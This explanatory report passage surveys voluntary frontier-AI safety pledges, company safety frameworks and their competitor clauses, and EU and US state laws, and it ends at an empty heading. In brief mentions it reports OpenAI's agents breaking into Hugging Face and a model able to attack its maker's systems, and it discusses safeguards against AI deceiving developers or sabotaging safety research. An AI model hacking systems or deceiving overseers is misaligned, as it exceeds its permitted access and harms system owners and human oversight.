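None of the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, had published a framework when Zhang and colleagues presented their paper in June 2026. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also signed a domestic set of AI Safety Commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. Zhipu and 01.AI were among the first to sign, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)*. The wording is so close to that of the Seoul pledges that Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought it could help companies around the world agree on good practice.

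The signatories promised to assess the safety of their models before releasing them, but they have published few results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies, including Z.ai and MiniMax, had released since 2021. It found safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6 per cent, and for only nine by launch day, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run other tests privately, and many of the models came out before any of these pledges.

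Chinese developers also answer to a regulator. Public chatbots and similar services must pass a security assessment before release, though Zhang and colleagues note that the rules mainly concern content and ordinary security rather than catastrophes. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticised Z.ai for "complete passivity" because it left its strategy on extreme risks entirely to the government.

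There were signs of change around the start of December 2026. DeepSeek, which never signed at Seoul, published a policy on systemic risk with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. MiniMax kept some abilities of its new M4 model out of the public version and offered them only to selected Chinese research institutions, after finding that M4 could break some modern encryption schemes and attack the company's own systems. These reports come from an article in a state-run newspaper, *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026). If they are right, DeepSeek has published the kind of policy that the three signatories still owed in June.

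### Cheap promises and expensive ones

If companies keep voluntary promises only when doing so benefits them, we would expect signatories to keep those that are easy or good for business and neglect those that are burdensome or hard for outsiders to see. The indicators in the White House study partly support this.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what models can do | 16 |
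| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report which uses are inappropriate | 15 |
| Report safety evaluations | 5 |
| Red-team for every risk on the White House's list | 2 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Describing what a model can do also advertises it. All sixteen companies scored the point for joining a forum because they belonged to the same government consortium. Far fewer companies published safety results, which might put customers off, or gave the government access to their models.

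Other results don't fit this explanation. Helping citizens to understand AI would be cheap and good publicity, yet no company scored a point for it. Half the companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, although such a scheme works best if people know about it. The study also cannot test whether companies neglect promises when nobody can see if they keep them, because it gives credit only for what is publicly visible.

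The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, who include the industry's fiercest competitors, had the six highest scores, and all of them published Seoul frameworks. Competition evidently does not stop a company from writing a policy, which takes some staff time and may reassure customers and politicians.

Companies have been less willing to keep promises that could force them to stop development. In February 2026, according to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective-action problems. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally, and that some of the four had made their promises conditional on what competitors do. This is the best evidence for the theory in the record of either pledge, because the companies kept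 their promise to publish a document but retreated from the one that could have let a rival overtake them. However, the evidence covers only four companies, and they may have had other reasons for retreating.

### Pledges as drafts for law

Supporters of the Seoul pledge did not expect it to be enough by itself. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said that regulation would have to accompany it. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said it helped "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". Wildeford compared this process to aviation, where airlines adopted safety standards voluntarily before the government turned them into rules. Trying a practice first shows whether it works, so lawmakers can avoid requiring something useless or harmful.

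Zhang and colleagues report that companies' frameworks informed binding rules in the European Union, California and New York. Publishing the frameworks also let outsiders grade them, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed all twelve on 65 criteria each. Without a published promise, a watchdog can call a company careless but cannot show that it has failed to meet its own standard.

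Lawmakers would have had a model to copy even without the Seoul pledges, because Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023 and METR proposed a general version later that month. The Seoul pledges probably led more companies to write frameworks. Companies that signed them promised one document by a fixed date, and anyone could check whether it existed, whereas the White House pledges covered general good conduct and set no date. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state exactly what would count as keeping them, suit each company's role in the industry and let the public check the results, for example through a report six months after signing.

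They also warn that a public promise can make a company seem to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing. King and Lenox had the same concern about the chemical code. If a pledge persuades politicians that a problem is under control, it may delay the law it was supposed to lead to. Wildeford also worried about time, since aviation had decades to turn its customs into rules and AI may not have that long.

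In California the change from pledge to law took about 19 months. Since January 2026 the state has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A month later Anthropic removed the promise to pause from its framework, which the law allowed because companies could still decide whether to include that promise.

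## Company safety frameworks and their clauses about competitors

The promise to pause that Anthropic dropped in February 2026 came from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it first published in September 2023. The policy was a set of if-then commitments. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to put stricter safeguards in place. If the safeguards weren't ready, it had to stop training or releasing such models until they were. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels. It described levels 2 and 3 in detail and left level 4 and above largely blank until it knew more about what later models could do.

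In the post announcing version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) said it had originally hoped that a rule that could block launches would push its own staff to build safeguards faster. It also hoped that other companies would adopt similar policies, which might grow into industry standards or laws. When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic hoped to use the test results to persuade rivals and governments to act as well. It hoped governments would be helping by the time the policy called for safeguards that no company could build alone.

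The rule did speed up work on safeguards. To meet level 3, Anthropic built filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons, and it put the whole level into force in May 2025 at what it considered a reasonable cost. The thresholds persuaded fewer people than Anthropic had hoped, because it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Once its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Meanwhile, the American government did little about AI safety. Anthropic also doubted that it could reach the highest levels by itself, citing a RAND report that judged security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

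The old promise always had exceptions. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as reckless development by a rogue state. In October 2024 Anthropic added a broader exception in a footnote, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept it. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer was passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world, because Anthropic's share of the danger would then be small. It would also have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate. Anthropic therefore overstated the contrast when it later said the old policy took no account of what rivals did.

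### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the policy's rewrite to "a collective action problem". Anthropic argued that if one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

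The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the industry should do. For AI that can automate AI research, Anthropic promises to start ambitious security projects, keep records of all critical development work and search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. Its recommendation for the industry is far more demanding. Under it, every frontier developer should be able to make a strong case that even teams backed by leading states could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic wrote of its recommendations for the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

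Anthropic also took on new publishing duties. It must maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding goals that it publicly grades itself on. Every three to six months, it must issue a Risk Report on what its models can do, how well its safeguards work and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development goes ahead.

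A stricter procedure applies if Anthropic goes ahead largely because rivals' models already make the world dangerous. In the report, Anthropic must then compare its models and safeguards with its rivals', explain how the comparison affected the decision and describe what it did to encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trustees have no financial interest in the company and can elect a majority of its board.

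Outside review is required only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that an independent researcher could not judge its conclusions.

### When Anthropic must still wait

The remaining duty to pause appears in an appendix on competitors. The last row of the table follows from the other rows and is not in the appendix.

| Situation | Anthropic's duty |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no rival soon will | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
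| There is strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, can contain the risk | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| There is strong evidence that a rival has a better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at no greater cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| The race is close, and some rival has weak safeguards or nobody can tell | None |

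Anthropic therefore does not have to wait in a close race against a careless rival, which is probably the most dangerous case. Its rule for when it leads resembles the pacing strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But in that model firms also keep pace with safety research when they are level, whereas Anthropic may race a level rival unless it has strong evidence that the rival is safe. Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

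### Revisions since February

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026 and left these three competitor commitments unchanged. In April it added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, a change that its policy updates page calls a clarification (Anthropic, 2026). Later that month it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and veto the reviewers. In July it reduced the number of employees who must see the complete Risk Report from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200, but it also committed to disclosing when it had removed material from the public version. The same page, as updated on 2 December 2026, still listed the July text as current.

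The definition of a highly capable model changed more, and both duties to delay depend on it. In February it meant a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) treats the threshold as met if either models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research. If a normal year's improvements are equivalent to having 9 times as much computing power, a year of doubled progress would be equivalent to having 81 times as much.

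The July revision also made clear that the threshold is met only if overall progress speeds up. If AI tools made research much faster but other factors slowed it by the same amount, Anthropic would not count the threshold as met.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this judgment on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on its current models. Meeting the threshold would oblige Anthropic to wait only if it also had clear evidence that no rival was close, or strong evidence that every rival who was close was safe.

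Such evidence is hard to get in a race. The evaluator METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the material could help other developers go faster. If its rivals are equally guarded, no developer can give the others the proof that would oblige them to wait.

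### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. That version required safeguards before OpenAI released a model with "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, and also during development if the capability was "Critical". If OpenAI rigorously confirmed that a rival had developed or released a system at either level without comparable safeguards, it could lower its own requirements in that area. It first had to judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

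Google DeepMind's clause was looser than OpenAI's, with no standard of proof and no comparable conditions. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do society little good unless every relevant developer adopted them. The company said its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

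| Framework | Trigger | Who decides | What the company must publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Clear evidence of a lead, or strong evidence that rivals are safe, creates a duty to delay | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and trust if rivals' risk is a major reason to proceed | A Risk Report, including a comparison with rivals if their risk helps to justify proceeding |
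| OpenAI, April 2025 | A confirmed case of a rival with a dangerous model and weaker safeguards permits lower safeguards | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group; the board can overrule them | The change itself, and information showing that its safeguards are still stronger |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers' failure to adopt similar measures may affect its own adoption | Internal councils | Nothing specific to the clause; it aimed to tell governments about serious risks it had not contained |

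Each company judges for itself what its rivals' conduct allows it to do. The frameworks differ most when a company doesn't know what its rivals are doing. OpenAI must then keep its safeguards, because it cannot confirm a breach, while Anthropic has no duty to delay, because it cannot confirm that its rivals are safe. But Anthropic now plans to keep its level 3 protections whatever its rivals do, whereas OpenAI's clause could apply to any safeguard in the areas it covers. In that respect, version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework is firmer than both OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's earlier footnote.

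### One breach among three developers

A competitor clause makes a promise less risky to make, because a company left holding back alone can join the race without breaking its word. It can also discourage the first breach. In the five-developer race described earlier, a developer got 5.5 when everyone held back and 16 when it raced alone, but if its breach released all the others to race too, it would soon get only 2. The clause deters a breach only if the others notice quickly and the developer that moved first has not already won.

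If the threat fails, though, the clause can lead other developers to weaken their safeguards too. In an example with invented numbers, developers A, B and C all have a clause like OpenAI's, and each adds 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe while its safeguards are at full strength. C then releases a model with weak safeguards, which adds 4 points. A confirms this and lowers its own safeguards to slightly above C's level, and B does the same.

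| Event | A | B | C | Total risk per year | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three keep their safeguards | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | – |
| C breaks ranks | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 233% |
| A responds | 3 | 0.5 | 4 | 7.5 | 50% |
| B responds | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 33% |

A and B each add 2.5 points, more than the whole industry's risk at the start. Yet each successive increase is smaller relative to the existing risk, so it gets easier to argue that one more company makes little difference. A strict reading of OpenAI's conditions would stop A, since a 50 per cent increase is surely meaningful. But A itself judges whether the increase is meaningful, and it does so while losing customers to C.

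The calculation assumes that the risks add up, and Conitzer's analysis of AI launches also depended on this. They may not add up for misuse. Someone who wants help with a weapon can go to C, so removing A's filters does little extra harm. Loss of control is different, because A's model can escape human control however badly C behaves. Competitor clauses are therefore easier to defend for filters on user requests than for precautions against losing control, but the frameworks do not clearly limit them to filters.

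If C later restores its safeguards, A and B could each cite the other's low standards under a clause as loose as Google DeepMind's, and neither would have to improve. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival it cites would prevent this, because A and B cannot each be more protective than the other.

More competitors make a breach more likely, and it can come from a developer that has made no commitments. Neither Mistral nor Z.ai had published a framework by July 2026, but a sufficiently capable model from either could give all the others a reason to relax their commitments.

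### A broken promise or an unworkable one

The case that Anthropic broke its promise under competition rests partly on timing. In May 2025, the month it first put level 3 into force, it narrowed the level's security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said the threats in question did not depend much on such people. On 10 February 2026 it reported that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated research was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the policy. A promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew this promise before ever having to act on it, citing the kind of pressure it was supposed to withstand.

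*The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges" while using its reputation for safety to win over investors and staff. The Center for AI Safety led the statement, which gathered more than 1,000 signatories, according to the centre's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). It appeared in November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. It is fair to say that Anthropic weakened its duty to pause, but not that it did so quietly, since it published the new text with a long explanation. One signatory co-founded xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, and Hendrycks, who directs the centre, has advised xAI.

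The defence is that no company could have kept the old promise properly. A company that cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold does not know when to stop, and one that needs a government's help to reach a security standard might have to stop indefinitely. Anthropic noted that it could have defined levels 4 and 5 loosely enough to meet them easily, but this would have preserved the promise in name only.

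Outsiders can also check more of the new duties. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, breaks its argument about misaligned AI into eight numbered claims and lists the limitations. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its weapons filters, almost three months ahead of its target. This is modest evidence, because Anthropic judged the result itself and could choose a target it expected to reach.

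In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic's public report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Zinner reports that METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the private version, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, argued from the published assessment that Anthropic had since crossed the threshold. Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, although it is not clear that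 the review led to the announcement.

This gave the public a much better view of Anthropic's judgement than the old promise did, but the company still controlled much of what METR could publish. Anthropic could veto an earlier review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, though it removed nothing. An outside review can also reveal that a company is taking a large risk without obliging it to stop.

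The two readings are compatible. The difficulty of measuring capabilities explains why Anthropic needed a different promise, but not why the new one doesn't require it to wait in a close race. Anthropic could have promised to pause whenever it judged the danger unacceptable in its own Risk Report, regardless of what its rivals were doing. It cited competition as its reason for not doing so, which supports the claim that a race undermines voluntary limits.

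Anthropic still paused after dropping the promise. In November 2026 it suspended the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). This was real restraint, since the company could have carried on selling. But a company can end such a pause whenever it likes, and holding back a release does not necessarily slow the research behind it.

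### The race to the top

Anthropic has long argued that competition can also improve safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few do, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Version 3.0 applies the idea to Anthropic itself by committing it to try to match a rival's better safeguard if that safeguard costs no more.

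The mechanism is plausible, because skilled researchers are scarce and a company can lose a good one by refusing a policy it could easily have adopted. The evidence for it is mostly the recollection of Amodei, who has an interest in the conclusion. Looking at what rivals copied is a better way to test the mechanism.

Other developers copied Anthropic's idea of a framework. OpenAI published its first in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, three and eight months after Anthropic. Both frameworks limited what the company would do with a model that became too dangerous. Anthropic counts this as a success, but the British government had also asked leading developers for their safety policies before the Bletchley summit, and METR and the Seoul pledge encouraged companies to adopt frameworks too. Some companies also built filters like Anthropic's against biological weapons, though others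 still had none in January 2026.

Exceptions for competitors spread among the companies, as published safety policies had earlier. Anthropic's footnote appeared in October 2024, Google DeepMind's clause in February 2025 and OpenAI's in April 2025. The companies may have added them independently, since they faced the same pressure. All three, and Meta, have also retreated from their promises to pause alone.

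This is roughly what one would expect if recruits and customers reward a company slightly for safety. The reward can justify writing a document or building a filter, but probably not a delay of several months while a competitor takes the market. Some precautions, such as careful testing of a model before the company's own staff start using it, earn no reward because outsiders cannot see them. Investors did not visibly punish Anthropic for its weaker pledge. Nine months after the revision, it raised more than $81 billion in the largest initial share sale on record, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks. The buyers had many other reasons to invest, so the sale is only weak evidence of how much they cared about the policy.

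Amodei also acknowledges that the race to the top works best for the leading company, but that being ahead speeds up the whole field. A developer that wants to set an example therefore has a reason to race, and its rivals have so far been more ready to copy its easier precautions than its willingness to stop.

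## European and American laws that build on voluntary codes

A law can require precautions that recruits and customers reward too little. Lawmakers have built on the industry's voluntary promises in two ways. The European Union imposes duties by statute and lets companies show that they meet them by following a voluntary code. California, New York and Illinois require each large developer to write and publish its own safety rules, then hold it to them. The European duties apply even to a company that promises nothing, whereas under the American laws a company largely decides how much it can be punished for.

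### Europe's duties and its code

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. It requires companies that offer general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, to keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their developers must test them, assess and reduce the risk of severe harm, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025.

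The details are in a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and requires signatories to examine four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. A signatory writes a safety framework, gives the Commission's AI Office a report on each new model and reports serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. It sets its own limit on acceptable risk but has to justify it to the AI Office.

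Signing the code gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies. In July 2025 guidelines, the Commission said it would focus on whether signatories followed the code, and that other companies could expect more requests for information. It can also take a company's commitments under the code into account when setting a fine, but signing does not give a company immunity.

The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach.

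Meta still has to meet every duty in the Act and show by other means that it does. The same applies to xAI for the duties on transparency and copyright. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in Europe, describes the choice in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* as signing the code or complying with its three chapters another way.

In the five-developer example, a developer gained 10.5 by staying out of a code that fined only its signatories. In Europe, a company that stays out gains only the freedom to choose how it complies with the law, and it may have to answer more questions.

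Signing is still weak evidence of good conduct. Mistral signed the code but had not published a safety framework as of July 2026. That does not prove a breach, because signatories submit their frameworks to the AI Office and have to publish only summaries, and only in some cases. But the public often cannot tell whether a signatory is complying, so the arrangement depends heavily on the regulator.

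### The Commission's first four months of enforcement

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, order a company to reduce risks and impose fines, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million.

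On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, Mätzler reports, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Until then its approach had been very cooperative. The office also opened a complaints tool, a channel for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build on the models. The requests went to more than 30 companies, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web. Some requests were about safety. Those about copyright and transparency went especially to companies that had skipped the AI Office's voluntary talks or had not published summaries of their training data. If the blog is right, the companies that cooperated least did attract more attention.

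The Commission has also threatened stronger measures. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was time for developers to "get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

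A recall could deter a company in an AI race better than a fine. A few months' lead may be worth more to the company than a fine of 3 per cent of its turnover, whereas taking its model off the European market would remove part of what it gained from that lead. But the company would keep its customers elsewhere and whatever its researchers had learned.

By early December the Commission does not appear to have fined a developer or restricted a model under these powers, so how it would treat a serious breach is still unknown. Its capacity is also limited. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, roughly one for each company said to have received a request. The Commission had no early warning when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Brando Benifei, who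 helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

### From SB 1047 to three state laws

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, be able to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors every year. It would also have exposed developers to liability, which the Carnegie Endowment noted was one of its most disputed provisions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by the technology industry association CCIA, attributes the veto to concerns that the bill was too broad and did not match its requirements to the risk.

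Its successor, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year (Mayer Brown, 2025). These developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework (California Legislature, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The framework must describe, among other things, how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what it does to reduce the danger. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as an incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

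When a large developer releases a new model, SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and any part that outsiders played, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). The developer must also regularly send the state an assessment of the catastrophic risks from using models inside the company, according to another firm, O'Melveny. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

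New York's RAISE Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, praised that version for requiring reasonable safeguards and forbidding the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law, and the rewrite dropped the ban on such releases. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has already opened registration for large developers.

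Illinois adopted SB 315 in July 2026. Its largest addition is an annual audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires audits, and that Illinois also requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting system for employees.

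| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Companies with the main safety duties | Those with systemic-risk models | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Same revenue threshold | Same revenue threshold |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2–15 days under the code | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent threat | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours for an imminent threat to life |
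| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover, if higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Outside check | The Commission can test models | None required | None required | Annual audit |

The Illinois deadlines and fines come from a summary by Illinois Senate Republicans (2026), and the Californian deadlines from an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The American fines are small for companies of this size, since a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than an hour.

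The duty to publish nevertheless applies equally to all the large developers it covers. Lawfare observes that SB 53 formalises what a few developers, such as Anthropic, already did and compels others to catch up, so rivals can no longer save effort by publishing nothing. Brookings likewise describes the law as levelling the playing field, since most of its duties are things the major companies already claimed to do. Each company still mostly decides how much caution to put behind its documents.

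### The advantage of a vague promise

Suppose two companies each release a model after two weeks of outside testing. One had promised four weeks in its framework, while the other had promised only "appropriate" testing. Both took the same care, but only the first broke the law, so its lawyers will probably advise it to promise "appropriate" testing in next year's framework.

Making a strict promise was always risky, because a company that broke it looked bad. SB 53 adds the risk of a fine. If the first company releases six models a year and expects to cut testing short for two of them, it risks fines of up to $2 million a year, or 0.02 per cent of $10 billion in revenue. The fines alone would hardly affect how it writes its framework, though a possible investigation or lawsuit might. With fines on the European scale, the same two breaches could cost it $600 million, and an exact promise would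 look reckless. Raising the fines without setting a minimum standard would therefore make promises vaguer.

The same difficulty applies to promises of restraint in a race. In Han and colleagues' model of pledges, refusing to pledge had a drawback for a developer, because the honest developers then raced too. Promising little under SB 53 does not have that drawback. The company's rivals remain bound by whatever stricter promises they made, and it can profit from their caution.

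Companies can also withdraw a promise. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that a developer can discard a commitment by publishing a new policy, and says that nothing in SB 53 stops it from writing, in effect, that "we do essentially nothing" about these risks. This is slightly overstated, because the law lists subjects that a framework must cover and requires developers to publish a justification for any material change, but a company can still cover a subject without promising much about it.

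Anthropic's policy revision of February 2026 has some of the features one would expect if SB 53 discouraged precise commitments. Almost eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic narrowed its duty to pause and put many of its other aims into a nonbinding roadmap. But it gave other reasons for the change and had begun to loosen the policy before the law existed, so the timing is suggestive at most. The new policy also committed Anthropic to detailed Risk Reports, so the law had not deterred it from all precise commitments.

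A similar incentive affects risk assessments. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that a company gains by testing less if it has to report only what its risk assessments find and no rule sets how thorough they must be. They propose minimum requirements for the assessments.

Some pressures, however, push developers toward more detailed frameworks. Business customers may want the detail, outside groups grade the published frameworks, and California can ask for more. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, counts the amount of detail in frameworks among the choices that will shape the law for years.

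### The accusations against OpenAI

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, about a month after the law took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. At that level, OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had also checked the Seoul pledges, said OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

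OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this model could not. It conceded that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It also admitted that it had no definitive test for this ability and relied on substitutes. A lawyer at Encode, an advocacy group, said the text did not look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

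The second set of accusations concerned a more exact promise. In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet the new legal requirements. In it, the company promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, the same four that the European code names. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers in the reports on the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project alleged at least three further breaches. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied, and that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its safety work. However, that framework includes no assessment of loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face attack had just brought to public attention.

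The factual part of this accusation is strong because anyone can check that the tiers are missing. Even if OpenAI assigned them privately, SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of the results of assessments made under the framework. A court might still accept that the company had done the same work under another name. If the court instead counted each missing tier as a separate violation, four missing tiers for each of three releases would make twelve violations, with a maximum total penalty of $12 million.

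The two disputes show how much wording matters. In February, OpenAI could defend itself by reading its own words differently. That was harder in September, because a promise to assign a number is easy to check. A company that studied both cases might well conclude that it should have promised less in May.

By early December no court or regulator had publicly found a breach of SB 53. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, but the title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws. Unfair competition law allows claims based on breaches of other statutes, so SB 53 could still be used in the case. The complaint accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that the company answered subpoenas with little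 more than public material and redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as part of a broader accusation of obstruction. If OpenAI did respond this way, a state that has to rely on companies for its evidence will struggle to enforce even a clear promise.

### An attack that may not have been reportable

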